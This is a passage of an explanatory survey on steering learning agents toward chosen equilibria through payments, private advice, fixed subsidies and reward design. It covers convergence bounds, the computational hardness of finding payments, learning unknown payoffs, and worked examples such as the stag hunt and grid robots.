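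The theorem leaves open whether a sufficiently high cap works in any particular game. It rules out a single cap for all games.

### Payments that grow with the length of the run

Zhang and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the largest payment grow with the number of rounds. If no agent visibly departs from the target, each agent receives a small bonus α. If any agent does, those that departed get nothing and each of the others receives a large payment P.

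An agent may have no good reason to follow the target until the others do. The large payment P removes this dependence. If two agents depart in the same round, one of them could have collected P by complying, so no-regret learners rarely depart together. When an agent does depart, the others are therefore almost always following the target. Because the target is an equilibrium, the departing agent gains nothing from the game and loses the bonus.

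If regret grows as √T, the large payment grows as T^(1/8), the average payment shrinks as T^(−1/8), and the distance from the target shrinks as T^(−1/4). Halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. In a game with 30 possible endings and regret of at most √T, the theorem guarantees an average payment of at most 0.1 only after about 10^21 rounds, and individual payments reach 4,800.

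*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a newer proof for the same payment rule. Its bound depends on the number of agents instead of the number of possible endings. For two agents, the bound is about 10^16 rounds for the same average payment, which is still far too many to be practical.

### How fast learners converge in experiments

Zhang and colleagues call the settings in their theorem very extreme and used smaller payments in their experiments. They tested the rule in four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, a smuggling game with bribes, a version of Battleship on two-by-two grids, and a contest between two drivers for passengers. The agents learned by CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm developed for poker, and played ten rounds without payments before steering began.

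In most cases, a payment P of 8 or less brought the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, whereas the theorem guarantees only that they get ever closer to it. Larger payments made them converge faster but cost more. Zhang and colleagues plot the speed but do not state the number of rounds.

Yorulmaz and Başar ran a two-agent stag hunt 20 times, with an overseer that recommended actions while it was still working out the best equilibrium. The agents followed its recommendations after their first few updates, but the recommendations improved more slowly. They were nearly random at first, so the agents moved towards choosing each action half the time, and only later towards joint cooperation. In two-player Kuhn poker, payments and distance from the target both fell over 50,000 rounds after an unsettled start.

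Convergence in the experiments is much faster than the bounds, largely because agents using CFR+ change their play before the overseer's money runs out. The experiments give some reason to expect ordinary learning algorithms to converge quickly in small games, but none of the agents was trying to extract payments.

### Equilibria that require advice

Some equilibria require agents to randomise, and payments alone may not be able to steer learners to them. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they differ. The overseer wants the equilibrium with the lowest combined earnings, in which each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin.

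Suppose that in every round the agents play an equilibrium of the game with payments included, and randomise only when no equilibrium without randomising exists. They never have regret. If the overseer offers little, they match. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the overseer has to pay each agent at least 2, since either would gain that much by switching. If it instead sets payments so that every equilibrium involves randomising, it has to promise one of the agents more than 2 in both mismatched outcomes. Each round therefore ends in either a match or a substantial payment, so the overseer cannot achieve both its goals.

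Private advice, which Monderer and Tennenholtz used for the two servers, solves the problem. The overseer tosses a separate coin for each agent to decide what to recommend. If the other agent follows its advice, A and B both earn 0 on average, so a small bonus for obeying makes obedience strictly better. The agents now only have to follow advice, not randomise, so the earlier payment schemes apply. With advice, Zhang and colleagues can steer agents to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium. This broad class of outcomes includes every ordinary Nash equilibrium, along with many in which the overseer coordinates the agents' actions or passes on information they lack.

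Sending agents advice doesn't remove the need for the overseer's preferred outcome to be an equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two agents that repeatedly decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The overseer knows the conditions and can send signals about them. If joint investment is not an equilibrium, signals and vanishing payments may not be enough to sustain it, and the overseer may have to pay a constant amount in every round.

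### Which parts are hard to compute

Once the overseer has a target equilibrium, it can calculate the payments for learners directly from a formula. As with conditional promises, it doesn't need to search for a transition path. However, it has to wait for the agents to learn and accept a small average payment, whereas the stepwise overseer asks whether it can pay nothing at all.

Choosing the target can still be hard, because an overseer may know only how to score outcomes for safety or total welfare. The difficulty of finding the best equilibrium depends on its type and on how the game is described:

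| What the overseer looks for | Form of the game | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Best Nash equilibrium | Two agents, all payoffs listed | NP-hard |
| Best coarse correlated equilibrium | All payoffs listed | Polynomial time |
| Best coarse correlated equilibrium | Many agents, compact description | Typically NP-hard |
| Best Bayes-correlated equilibrium | Several steps, whole game tree listed | Polynomial time |

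A coarse correlated equilibrium is a random plan for all the agents from which none would gain by committing to a fixed action in advance. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) explain in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* that finding the best one is a linear program when all payoffs are listed. Games with many agents need compact descriptions, which make the problem hard again. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) presents this as the problem of a mediator trying to maximise welfare, and extends the hardness result to approximate equilibria. The polynomial-time result for Bayes-correlated equilibria assumes that the overseer sees the full state of the game when it gives advice.

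Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, computationally bounded no-regret learners in two-agent games with n actions each need roughly n rounds in the worst case to get very close to the best coarse correlated equilibrium. This holds even if the learners know the entire game and a central party coordinates them.

An overseer can also search for the best equilibrium while it steers. Zhang and colleagues give a method that works when the overseer sees the agents' whole strategies, with a bound that shrinks as T^(−1/6), where T is the number of rounds. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many when the target equilibrium is known. They left open whether an overseer can search and steer at once in multi-step games when it sees only the course of play.

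Yorulmaz and Başar showed in November 2026 that it is, under a stronger assumption about the agents. The overseer labels each round, and every agent must learn without regret on each label's rounds separately. Over T rounds, the distance from the target and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink as T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink as T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. Their overseer doesn't know the agents' payoffs at the start. Most earlier work on steering assumes the payoffs are known, according to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025).

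Their result limits the number of rounds, but each round may require an enormous calculation. The method keeps a separate probability for every combination of complete strategies, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game. If two agents each face 20 situations with two actions in each, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, combinations.

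## Paying without knowing the agents' payoffs or seeing their effort

The hardness theorems assume that the overseer knows the whole game and only has to calculate the cheapest payments. A real overseer may not know the agents' payoffs, and more computing power wouldn't provide that information.

The overseer sometimes needs very little information to set payments. Suppose it knows that joint cooperation is an equilibrium of the two-agent stag hunt and that all payoffs lie between 0 and 5. Promising to pay 5 to an agent that cooperates while its partner plays safe is then certain to be enough. The exact payoffs matter if the overseer doesn't know which outcomes are equilibria, or if it expects to pay regularly.

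### Learning payoffs from an agent's choices

An overseer can measure an agent's payoffs by raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, but only if the agent responds at once. A no-regret learner can respond late. Suppose two actions have the same payoff, and the overseer pays 1 for the first action for 100 rounds and then 1 for the second for 100 rounds. An agent that always takes the paid action collects 200, while either action alone would have collected 100, so its regret is −100. It can now ignore a payment of 1 for another 100 rounds and still have no regret, so the overseer can't infer its payoffs from its choices in those rounds.

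*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* avoids this problem by using a zero-sum game in which the overseer tries to minimise the agent's total earnings. The overseer offers a payment for each action, and the payments must average 1. After every round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the others. If the agent favours an action, that action's payment falls until the agent has no reason to prefer it. The payments then cancel the differences between the agent's payoffs.

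In the stag hunt with payoffs divided by 5, an agent whose partner always plays safe earns 0 from cooperating and 0.4 from playing safe. The overseer starts by offering 1 for each action. In a run of 20,000 rounds, each time the agent plays safe, the overseer lowers the payment for safe play by 0.005 and raises the payment for cooperating by the same amount. An agent that always picks the better action plays safe for about 40 rounds, until the payments reach 0.8 and 1.2. It then switches back and forth, and the payments stay close to these values. Their difference, 0.4, tells the overseer how much more the agent earns from playing safe without payments. With a slower learner, the payments may overshoot, but their averages still converge, because average play in a zero-sum game approaches an equilibrium when neither side has regret.

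The overseer can learn only the differences in payoff between an agent's own actions. In the stag hunt, it finds that cooperating is better by 1 against a cooperator and worse by 2 against a safe player. These differences also fit a game in which joint cooperation earns each agent 1 and joint safe play earns each 2. The overseer can therefore identify the equilibria but can't tell which one the agents would prefer. Knowing the equilibria is enough if the overseer has its own measure of safety, but not if it wants to maximise the agents' welfare.

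### How many rounds learning takes

For one agent with m actions and regret of at most C√T over T rounds, the overseer needs on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds to learn the payoffs to within ε. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

With several agents, the overseer studies one at a time. It pays the others to play a particular combination of actions, learns the chosen agent's payoffs against that combination, and moves on to the next. It also sends each agent a private signal, which is either an action to play or a notice that the agent's payoffs are being studied. Each agent must have no regret on the rounds for each signal separately. Otherwise, an agent could delay the learning by playing poorly while being studied and offsetting that regret with gains from rounds where it followed instructions.

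The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of strategy profiles, but the exponents are high. If regret is at most √T, the bound for an error of 0.1, ignoring a constant factor, is about 500,000 rounds for two agents with two actions each and 120 million for four such agents.

No method can avoid a steep increase in the number of rounds as agents are added. Thirty agents with two actions each have about 16 billion payoff differences, but in a round where nobody randomises, the overseer sees only which of two actions each agent chose. Even if each difference could take only two values, the overseer would need more than 500 million rounds to learn them all. A game in which each agent responds to only a few others has far fewer payoffs to learn, so this argument doesn't rule out faster methods there.

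The overseer also has to pay the agents while it learns their payoffs. The agent under study receives about 1 per round, the size of the largest possible payoff, and each agent that keeps its action fixed receives up to 2. In the worst case, the total payment has to grow with the number of rounds. The proof adds an agent that can shut the game down, so that the others get nothing no matter what they do. Shutting it down earns this agent 1, so the overseer has to pay it 1 in every round to observe the others.

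### Steering with the learned payoffs

Once the overseer has estimated the payoffs, it uses a linear program to find the best combination of recommendations and payments under which no agent would gain by disobeying. This takes time polynomial in the number of profiles. The overseer then steers the agents much as it would if it had known the payoffs, but adds 2ε to each payment to cover errors in its estimates.

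The overseer's average result, meaning the value of the outcomes minus the payments, falls short of the best possible plan by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4). Steering with known payoffs converges at the same rate in one-shot games, but when the payoffs are unknown, the constant grows with the number of profiles. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* also proves that even an overseer that knew the game from the start couldn't guarantee a better long-run result than this plan against every kind of no-regret learner. Not knowing the payoffs therefore delays the overseer, possibly for a very long time, but doesn't lower the long-run average it can guarantee.

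The best plan may include payments that never end, if the outcome is worth more to the overseer than it costs. Suppose two agents each choose X or Y. Agent 1 earns 1 if they differ, agent 2 earns 1 if they match, and the overseer must prevent both from choosing X. It recommends the other three combinations equally often. When agent 2 is advised to choose X, it knows agent 1 was advised to choose Y, so it would gain 1 by switching to Y. The overseer therefore pays it 1 to obey, which averages 1/3 per round. The payment has to depend on the advice as well as the actions, because otherwise agent 2 would also be tempted to choose X when advised to choose Y, and preventing that would cost more.

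The proposal leaves open whether an overseer can steer agents without learning all their payoffs first, and whether it can learn the payoffs of several agents without sending signals.

### When the learning rule is unknown

Huang, Thoma and colleagues study the opposite problem, in which the overseer knows the agents' payoffs but not how they learn. They consider Markovian agents, meaning that each agent's next strategy depends only on its current strategy and current rewards. They motivate this choice with evidence that people rely heavily on recent experience, whereas keeping regret low usually requires processing the whole history.

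Before interacting with the agents, the overseer simulates every learning rule on its list and chooses a strategy for the entire run. It chooses the strategy that maximises the average, across the rules, of a weighted score for the agents' final behaviour minus the total payments. The strategy can react to the agents' earlier responses, so the overseer narrows down which rule they follow while steering them. When the list is short, the overseer keeps a running probability for each rule and bases its payments on those probabilities.

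The test ran for 500 steps in the two-agent stag hunt. The agents' learning speed varied at random around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the overseer didn't know which. A run counted as a success if the agents' final total payoff was within 0.01 of the maximum.

| Overseer's strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost with slow learners | Success with fast learners | Cost with fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
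| Assumes slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to their responses | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

If both learning speeds are equally likely, adapting costs 8.3 on average, compared with 9.4 for always assuming slow learners. But when the learners are slow, adapting fails in 13 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for always assuming slow learners. An overseer that cares much more about safety than money would do better to assume slow learners here.

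When the list of possible rules is long, the overseer spends the first part of the run identifying the rule and the rest steering the agents as if its best guess were correct. In a test with ten agents, each agent learned faster once one action became clearly better than the other. The overseer had to identify where each agent sped up, with four possibilities per agent and so about a million combinations. Using payments designed to reveal the differences, it found the right combination almost every time within 30 steps, compared with more than 300 for random payments. It then brought the agents close to the best outcome at a cost comparable to that of an overseer that knew the rule from the start.

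In another experiment, agents that were neural networks with thousands of parameters played a stag hunt on a grid. The overseer saw only their recent moves. The agents settled on hunting hares without payments, but learned to hunt the stag together when they were paid.

### Agents that share a changing environment

In some settings, agents' actions today change the conditions they face tomorrow. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of countries that pollute the same waters. In a linear-quadratic game, the state of the environment changes linearly with the agents' actions. Each agent's cost is a weighted sum of squares that grows with its effort and with the state's distance from its target. The weights and targets are private.

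The overseer announces taxes and subsidies that depend linearly on the state and the agents' actions. If it knew the agents' preferences, it could calculate payments that make the socially best course of action the only equilibrium, with the taxes exactly covering the subsidies. Because actions vary continuously and costs are quadratic, the calculation needs only linear algebra, not the search through combinations used in the stepwise model.

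When the agents' preferences are private, the overseer estimates them over repeated seasons. In each season it announces payments, the agents play the resulting equilibrium, and it receives a noisy record of what they did. It then updates its estimates and calculates the next payments as if those estimates were correct, adding small random changes. Without these changes, the payments would settle, the agents would keep behaving the same way, and new seasons would add little information.

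Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the average excess social cost and the average net budget both tend to zero as the random changes shrink. The guaranteed rate is much slower when more variables describe the environment. With the best choice of settings, halving the bound on excess cost takes about 32 times as many seasons for two variables and about two million times as many for ten.

The simulation covered three countries and two bodies of water. The error of the method with random changes kept falling, and its average excess cost and net budget both approached zero. A method that estimated preferences without random changes stopped improving at a much larger error. The test was easy because the observations contained very little noise and the random changes shrank so slowly that they would still be 81 per cent of their original size after 1,000 monthly seasons, or 83 years. The agents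 also had to find the new equilibrium at once every season, and the stag hunt shows that learning agents may not do this.

### Known payoffs can still leave a difficult search

Knowing the agents' payoffs doesn't guarantee that a standard optimisation method will find good payments. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) tested side payments to two simulated robots on a six-by-six grid. Each robot earned 10 for reaching its main goal, 8 for a less desirable one, and −5 for entering a fire. The overseer knew the robots' rewards and how they moved, and wanted both to reach the less desirable goals.

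Their method adjusts the payments and the robots' strategies together in small steps, while requiring each robot's strategy to stay a best response to its payments. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, where no small change appears to help. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts:

| Starting strategies | Final payment to robot 1 | Final payment to robot 2 | Overseer's result after costs |
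|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the robots | 1.62 | 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Best for the overseer | 3.23 | 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to reach the less desirable goals, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 | 0.51 | 1.75 |

A smaller example from Wei and colleagues shows why the method can get stuck. One robot changes course for a payment of 1 and the other for a payment of 2. The overseer gains 5 if either changes course and 6 if both do. Its best plan is to pay only the first robot, for a net gain of 4. But if it starts by paying nothing and adjusts in small steps, it never reaches that plan, because a small payment costs money without changing either robot's course. With two robots, the overseer could compare all four sensible plans, but the number of plans doubles with each additional robot.

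### Private costs

An overseer may see exactly what agents do without knowing what it costs them. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each decide whether to take part in a project. The overseer has a fixed budget and knows the value of every possible group of participants. Its payment rule can depend on who takes part but not on their costs.

If the overseer knew the costs, it could choose a group, offer each member its cost plus a small bonus, and offer everyone else nothing. Each member would then do best by taking part, whatever the others did, and anyone else with a positive cost would stay out. Choosing the best affordable group is NP-hard, but if extra participants never reduce the total value and each adds less as the group grows, a fast algorithm can guarantee about 63 per cent of the best value.

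For private costs, Anagnostides and colleagues propose the marginal-contribution rule, under which each participant receives

budget × (value of the whole group − value of the group without it) / value of the whole group.

Suppose an overseer has a budget of 12 to pay two agents to look for faults in a system. Each can find six faults, three of which the other can also find, so together they find nine. An agent that works alone receives the whole budget. If both work, each finds three faults that the other misses and receives 12 × 3/9 = 4. If working costs the first agent 3 and the second 5, only the first works, and the overseer learns of six faults. If the overseer had known these costs, it could have paid both agents enough to find all nine.

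The rule can't lose much more than this when each agent's cost is small compared with the budget. Suppose no cost exceeds 10 per cent of the budget:

1. An agent stays out only if its payment for joining would not exceed its cost. If that cost is 10 per cent of the budget, joining would raise the group's value by at most 11 per cent.
2. The members of the best affordable group have costs that add up to no more than the budget. Those that stay out could therefore add at most 111 per cent of the current value between them.
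3. The best group is thus worth at most 2.11 times as much as the current one, so the overseer gets at least 47 per cent of the best value.

As individual costs become smaller relative to the budget, the guarantee approaches half. No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half, even with unlimited computing time. This limit comes entirely from missing information, because the same rule has to serve every possible set of costs, and an equilibrium it must allow for one set can be far from optimal for another.

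Some natural alternatives do worse. If the overseer splits its budget equally, agents that contribute almost nothing can crowd out a valuable one. For example, if the budget is 100 and ten such agents take part at no cost to themselves, a valuable agent with a cost of 10 would stay out because its share would be only 9.09. Another option is to pay each agent its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Under this rule there may be no stable group, meaning that whichever agents take part, someone gains by joining or leaving. The startup Parallel uses estimates of the Shapley value to pay publishers when AI agents use their work.

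A stable group always exists under the marginal-contribution rule, but the agents may need exponentially many moves to reach it. Finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PLS, which covers searches for a solution that no single small change improves. Even if the overseer doesn't find a stable group, the average value is guaranteed to approach at least 40 per cent of the best, provided the agents are no-regret learners and no cost exceeds 10 per cent of the budget. The same guarantee holds for payments based on the Shapley value.

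These results assume that extra participants do no harm. If harmful agents can take part at no cost to themselves, no rule that only makes payments can guarantee any fraction of the best value, since the overseer cannot charge them for joining.

### Hidden effort

Contract theory deals with the reverse case, in which the overseer knows what each action costs but can't see who did what. The overseer sees only whether the joint project succeeded, and promises each agent a share of the reward for success.

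Suppose success is worth 1 to the overseer and two agents can each work at a cost of 0.06. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. An agent whose partner works raises the chance of success by 0.3, so it must be promised 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 on success to make working worthwhile. Motivating both agents therefore leaves the overseer with an expected 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Motivating only one takes a promise of 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 and leaves the overseer with 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. If the overseer could see the agents' work and pay for it directly, it would keep 0.8 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.68.

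Now suppose the project can succeed only if both agents work, again with probability 0.8. A share of 0.075 each is enough to make working worthwhile for each agent if the other works, and the overseer keeps the full 0.68. But this is a stag hunt, so there is also a worse equilibrium in which neither agent works. A larger share can't move them out of it, because an agent that works alone produces nothing to share. The standard model leaves out the problem of moving the agents to the better equilibrium, because it assumes they play whichever equilibrium the overseer recommends.

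Even with that assumption, finding the best contract can be very hard. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, study agents that each choose any set of costly actions. Earlier hardness proofs needed a growing number of agents, while theirs need only two. They divide the overseer's task into three parts. It has to consider every critical contract, meaning the smallest shares that support a particular combination of actions. It has to find those contracts, and it has to identify the best equilibrium under each one. Any of the three can be the only source of difficulty, depending on how the actions combine:

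| How actions combine | Critical contracts | Finding them | Best equilibrium for a given contract | Best contract overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action makes others more useful | Too many | Easy | Easy | No guarantee within any factor |
| Redundant actions add nothing, and actions have different weights | Few | Easy | Hard | Within a constant factor, but not arbitrarily close |
| Some other kinds of substitutes | Few | Hard | Easy | Within a constant factor, but not arbitrarily close |
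| Redundant actions add nothing, and actions have equal weights | Few | Easy | Easy | Exact |

The entries apply to small, fixed numbers of agents, and the first two hardness results assume P ≠ NP.

When actions reinforce one another, the proof starts from the subset-sum problem of choosing numbers that add up to an exact target. As the overseer raises one agent's share and lowers the other's by the same amount, the agents' best actions correspond in turn to every possible subset. The overseer can earn more than zero only if one of these subsets adds up to the target. This rules out any multiplicative guarantee, for the same reason as with transition paths. For games with few critical contracts, however, Ezra and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best one exactly.

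In the second row of the table, the same contract has many equilibria, and choosing the best is as hard as dividing items into two groups so that as many of the given triples as possible have items in both. In the third row, one profitable contract is hidden among exponentially many possible ones. It works only because the agents are exactly indifferent. Paying one of them slightly more can make the other stop some of its work, so the overseer can't find the contract by testing nearby ones. The proof for this row counts the queries an algorithm needs, so it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

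For larger groups, the guarantees depend on how strongly the agents' work overlaps. For the kinds of substitutes in the table, earlier research found fast algorithms that come within a constant factor of the best contract, whatever the number of agents. A broader class requires only that two sets of actions together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, and the best earlier guarantee for it was a factor proportional to the number of agents, n. Ezra and colleagues reduce this factor to one proportional to √n, which earlier work had shown to be the best possible. With 100 agents, that is roughly 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants. Their algorithm either relies on a single agent or divides the agents into groups of about √n and offers the members of one group equal shares and everyone else nothing.

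## Subsidies fixed in advance on states or network links

Conditional promises require the overseer to observe every agent, but many real subsidies do not. A city might cover part of the cost of a cable, or reward delivery robots for using a particular street, without checking what anyone else does. The overseer publishes a list of subsidies once, and agents benefit whenever they use a subsidised link or reach a subsidised state. The cheapest list is often hard to compute, but in some settings the overseer can calculate a modest budget that is certain to be enough.

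### Keeping two robots apart

*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move a shared system from state to state indefinitely. Each agent earns a whole-number payoff in every state and tries to maximise its long-run average payoff. The overseer knows the whole game and wants the agents' behaviour to satisfy a written property. It has a budget for extra rewards, each for one agent in one state. The paper calls the overseer's problem equilibrium design.

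The longer version, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024), gives an example with two robots on a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot shuttles between two diagonally opposite corners. A move costs 1, and reaching the next corner earns 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, so each robot averages ½ per step, whether it goes through the upper or the lower middle square. If both robots keep entering the same middle square at the same time, they keep colliding, but neither can earn more by changing its route. The game therefore has equilibria with endless collisions as well as equilibria with none.

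The overseer can offer one robot an extra reward of 1 each time it completes a trip through the lower middle square, and offer the other robot the same for trips through the upper middle square. Each robot then averages 1 per step on its own route and less on any other, so no equilibrium has endless collisions.

Gutierrez and colleagues define the cost of a scheme as the sum of the rewards on its list, counting each one once. This list has four rewards of 1, one for each robot in each direction, so it costs 4. But each robot collects 1 every two steps, so the overseer pays an average of 1 per step for as long as the robots run. The budget limits the sum of the listed rewards but doesn't limit how much the overseer actually pays.

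### Writing down a safety property

The overseer writes its property in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step, now or later", and ¬ means "not". Two possible safety properties for the robots are:

- G ¬collision: the robots never collide.
- F G ¬collision: from some point on, the robots never collide.

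The subsidies above guarantee only F G ¬collision, meaning that collisions eventually stop. No subsidies can guarantee G ¬collision, meaning that collisions never happen, in every equilibrium of this game. Each robot's payoff is a long-run average, so it loses nothing by colliding any finite number of times before it settles into its best route. Equilibrium design for agents with long-run average payoffs is therefore unsuitable for preventing an accident that must not happen even once.

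Gutierrez and colleagues also study a restricted class of properties called GR(1). These have the form "if certain conditions recur forever, then other conditions recur forever". The property F G ¬collision belongs to this class because it is equivalent to "if collisions recur forever, then something impossible recurs forever".

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

The overseer can ask for the property to hold in at least one equilibrium, or in every equilibrium. (In the latter case, at least one equilibrium must also exist.) The difficulty of deciding whether a budget is enough depends on both this choice and the class of properties:

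| The property must hold in | GR(1) properties | All LTL properties |
|---|---|---|
| Some equilibrium | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Every equilibrium | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A guarantee that some equilibrium is safe is weak. The robot game meets it without subsidies, since a collision-free equilibrium already exists, yet the robots may still end up in an equilibrium where they collide. The guarantee is enough only if the overseer has another way to bring the agents to the safe equilibrium, such as a transition path. If every equilibrium is safe, the overseer doesn't have to worry about where the agents start, as long as they settle into an equilibrium.

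For GR(1) properties, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to the "some" version. The solution consists of the rewards and, for each agent, a plan for the others to punish it if it leaves the agreed path. The check has three steps:

1. Calculate the most that each agent could earn while the others punish it.
2. Remove every move at which some agent could escape to a state where it would earn more than this.
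3. Use a linear program to look for a repeating cycle that satisfies the property and gives each agent at least as much as it would earn under punishment.

No such check is known for the "every" version, because the overseer also has to rule out all the unsafe equilibria. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response. The hardness proof starts from the problem of setting one group of variables in a logical formula so that the formula is true whatever values the other group takes. If P = NP, every problem in Σ₂ᵖ could also be solved quickly, but most complexity theorists expect these problems to be harder than those in NP.

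PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With full LTL, the problem is PSPACE-hard even with one agent, no payoffs and no budget, because checking whether a system can satisfy an LTL property is already PSPACE-complete. Similarly, the "some" version for GR(1) is NP-hard because it is difficult to tell whether a game has any equilibrium, and neither proof relies on the choice of rewards.

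The rewards alone make it hard to find the smallest sufficient budget, even with one agent. Gutierrez and colleagues show this using the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest tour of a set of cities. Suppose the most expensive road costs 10. The agent can stop travelling and earn 10 per step forever, or take a road of cost c and earn 10 − c. To keep it visiting every city, the overseer has to cover the full cost of the roads on its tour, so the smallest budget equals the cost of the cheapest tour.

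An overseer with a good solver for NP problems could still find the smallest budget that makes a GR(1) property hold in some equilibrium by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets. With a range of a million, this takes about 20 runs. Gutierrez and colleagues limit the range to the number of states minus one, multiplied by the sum of what each agent could earn after leaving the path. This requires payoffs of zero or more, which the overseer can ensure by adding a constant to each agent's payoffs. For ten agents that could each earn 5, in a system with 1,000 states, the limit is 49,950, which is useful for the search but too large to reassure an overseer about the budget.

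### Equilibria that rest on threats

Requiring every equilibrium to be safe can cost more when agents interact indefinitely, because they can threaten one another. A state may record the agents' last actions, so the model includes a repeated version of the two-agent stag hunt. In a single round, a promise of slightly more than 2 for cooperating alone is enough to make every equilibrium safe.

In the repeated game, even a reward of 3 is too small. Suppose agent 2 always plays safe, and agent 1 cooperates but would switch to playing safe forever if agent 2 ever cooperated. Agent 1 then collects 3 per round from the overseer, and agent 2 earns 4 per round from the game. Agent 2 could earn 5 in one round by cooperating, but it would earn at most 3 in each later round, so it keeps playing safe. Agent 1 can't gain by changing its strategy either, because it would earn only 2 by playing safe. The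 two strategies form an equilibrium in which the agents never cooperate at the same time.

A reward of 5 for cooperating while the other agent defects removes every such equilibrium. Each agent can now guarantee itself 5 by always cooperating, and lasting joint cooperation is the only pattern that gives both agents at least 5. The list costs 10 under Gutierrez and colleagues' definition, although the overseer pays nothing once both agents cooperate.

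### Adding welfare and memory

A scheme that keeps a system safe may leave some agents badly off. In a variant of the robot game, one robot loses 2 per move instead of 1, so its payoff averages −½ per step in equilibrium. If payoffs represent energy, that robot eventually runs out. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore require a minimum for either the agents' total payoff or the worst-off agent's payoff, and state that this leaves all four entries in the table unchanged. However, their definition requires the minimum to hold in every equilibrium of the subsidised game, while their method for "some" checks it only in the equilibrium it finds.

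*Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) lets rewards depend on history. A reward machine is a small program that tracks relevant past events and sets rewards accordingly. In the paper's example, a robot can carry goods to a destination through a left or a right corridor, and the overseer prefers the left because the right is under maintenance. A reward for entering the left corridor makes the robot go in and out of it without delivering anything. A reward for reaching the destination lets it use either corridor. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 at the destination only if the robot came through the left corridor.

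This example needs memory only because rewards must be whole numbers. Fixed rewards of 0.1 for the left corridor and 0.2 for the destination would also make the robot deliver through the left corridor, and they would cost the overseer less. Memory is essential if the overseer wants the robot to alternate between the corridors. With fixed rewards, the robot earns the average of what it would get from always going left and always going right, so alternating can never be strictly better than both.

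Najib and Perelli score the overseer by its long-run average after payments, and ask whether a machine can raise this score by a given amount in the best or worst equilibrium. They show that an overseer with a solver for NP problems can answer either question in polynomial time, and that each question is NP-hard or coNP-hard (as hard as proving that an NP problem has no solution). Reaching the exact optimum may require unlimited memory, so their method accepts a small error. These results are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the budget here limits the payment in each step instead of the total on the list.

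### Steering one learning agent away from unsafe actions

Choosing rewards can be hard even when there is only one agent. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues study a reinforcement learning agent, which chooses a policy (an action for each state) to maximise its total reward over time. Some actions are unacceptable in some states. The overseer changes the agent's rewards so that every policy that earns close to the highest total reward avoids unacceptable actions in all the states it reaches. The overseer can raise or lower rewards, and wants to change them as little as possible while keeping the agent good at its original task.

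The cost of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards. Banihashem and colleagues prove that approximating the minimum cost is NP-hard, even if the overseer doesn't care how well the agent performs its original task. With |S| states and |A| actions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor much smaller than √(|S| × |A|) of the minimum unless P = NP. For 1,000 states and ten actions, that factor is roughly 100.

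The difficulty comes from the number of acceptable policies. If 50 states each have two acceptable actions, there are 2^50 acceptable policies, or about 10^15. Earlier work found a tractable way to make an agent adopt one named policy, and Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximate method for a more general version of that problem. An overseer that names a policy can therefore find suitable rewards, but a different acceptable policy might be far cheaper to induce. The same is true of conditional promises. Both hardness proofs are reductions from exact cover.

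The problem becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the overseer can then deal with each state separately. Suppose the best acceptable action in a state earns 4, an unacceptable one earns 10, and the acceptable action must end up earning 1 more. Raising the acceptable action's reward to 11 costs 7, where cost is the Euclidean length of the change in rewards. Raising it to 7.5 and lowering the other to 6.5 costs only about 4.9. When actions do affect later states, changing a reward in one state also changes the value of every route that leads there, so the overseer can't deal with each state separately.

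For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with one in which the overseer chooses a single acceptable policy and makes it the agent's best. This adds at most a fixed amount to the optimal objective, which combines the cost of the changes with the agent's performance. The amount is small if the chosen policy has to beat the others by only a small margin and no policy visits any state very rarely. Choosing the policy is still NP-hard, so they use a local search that isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

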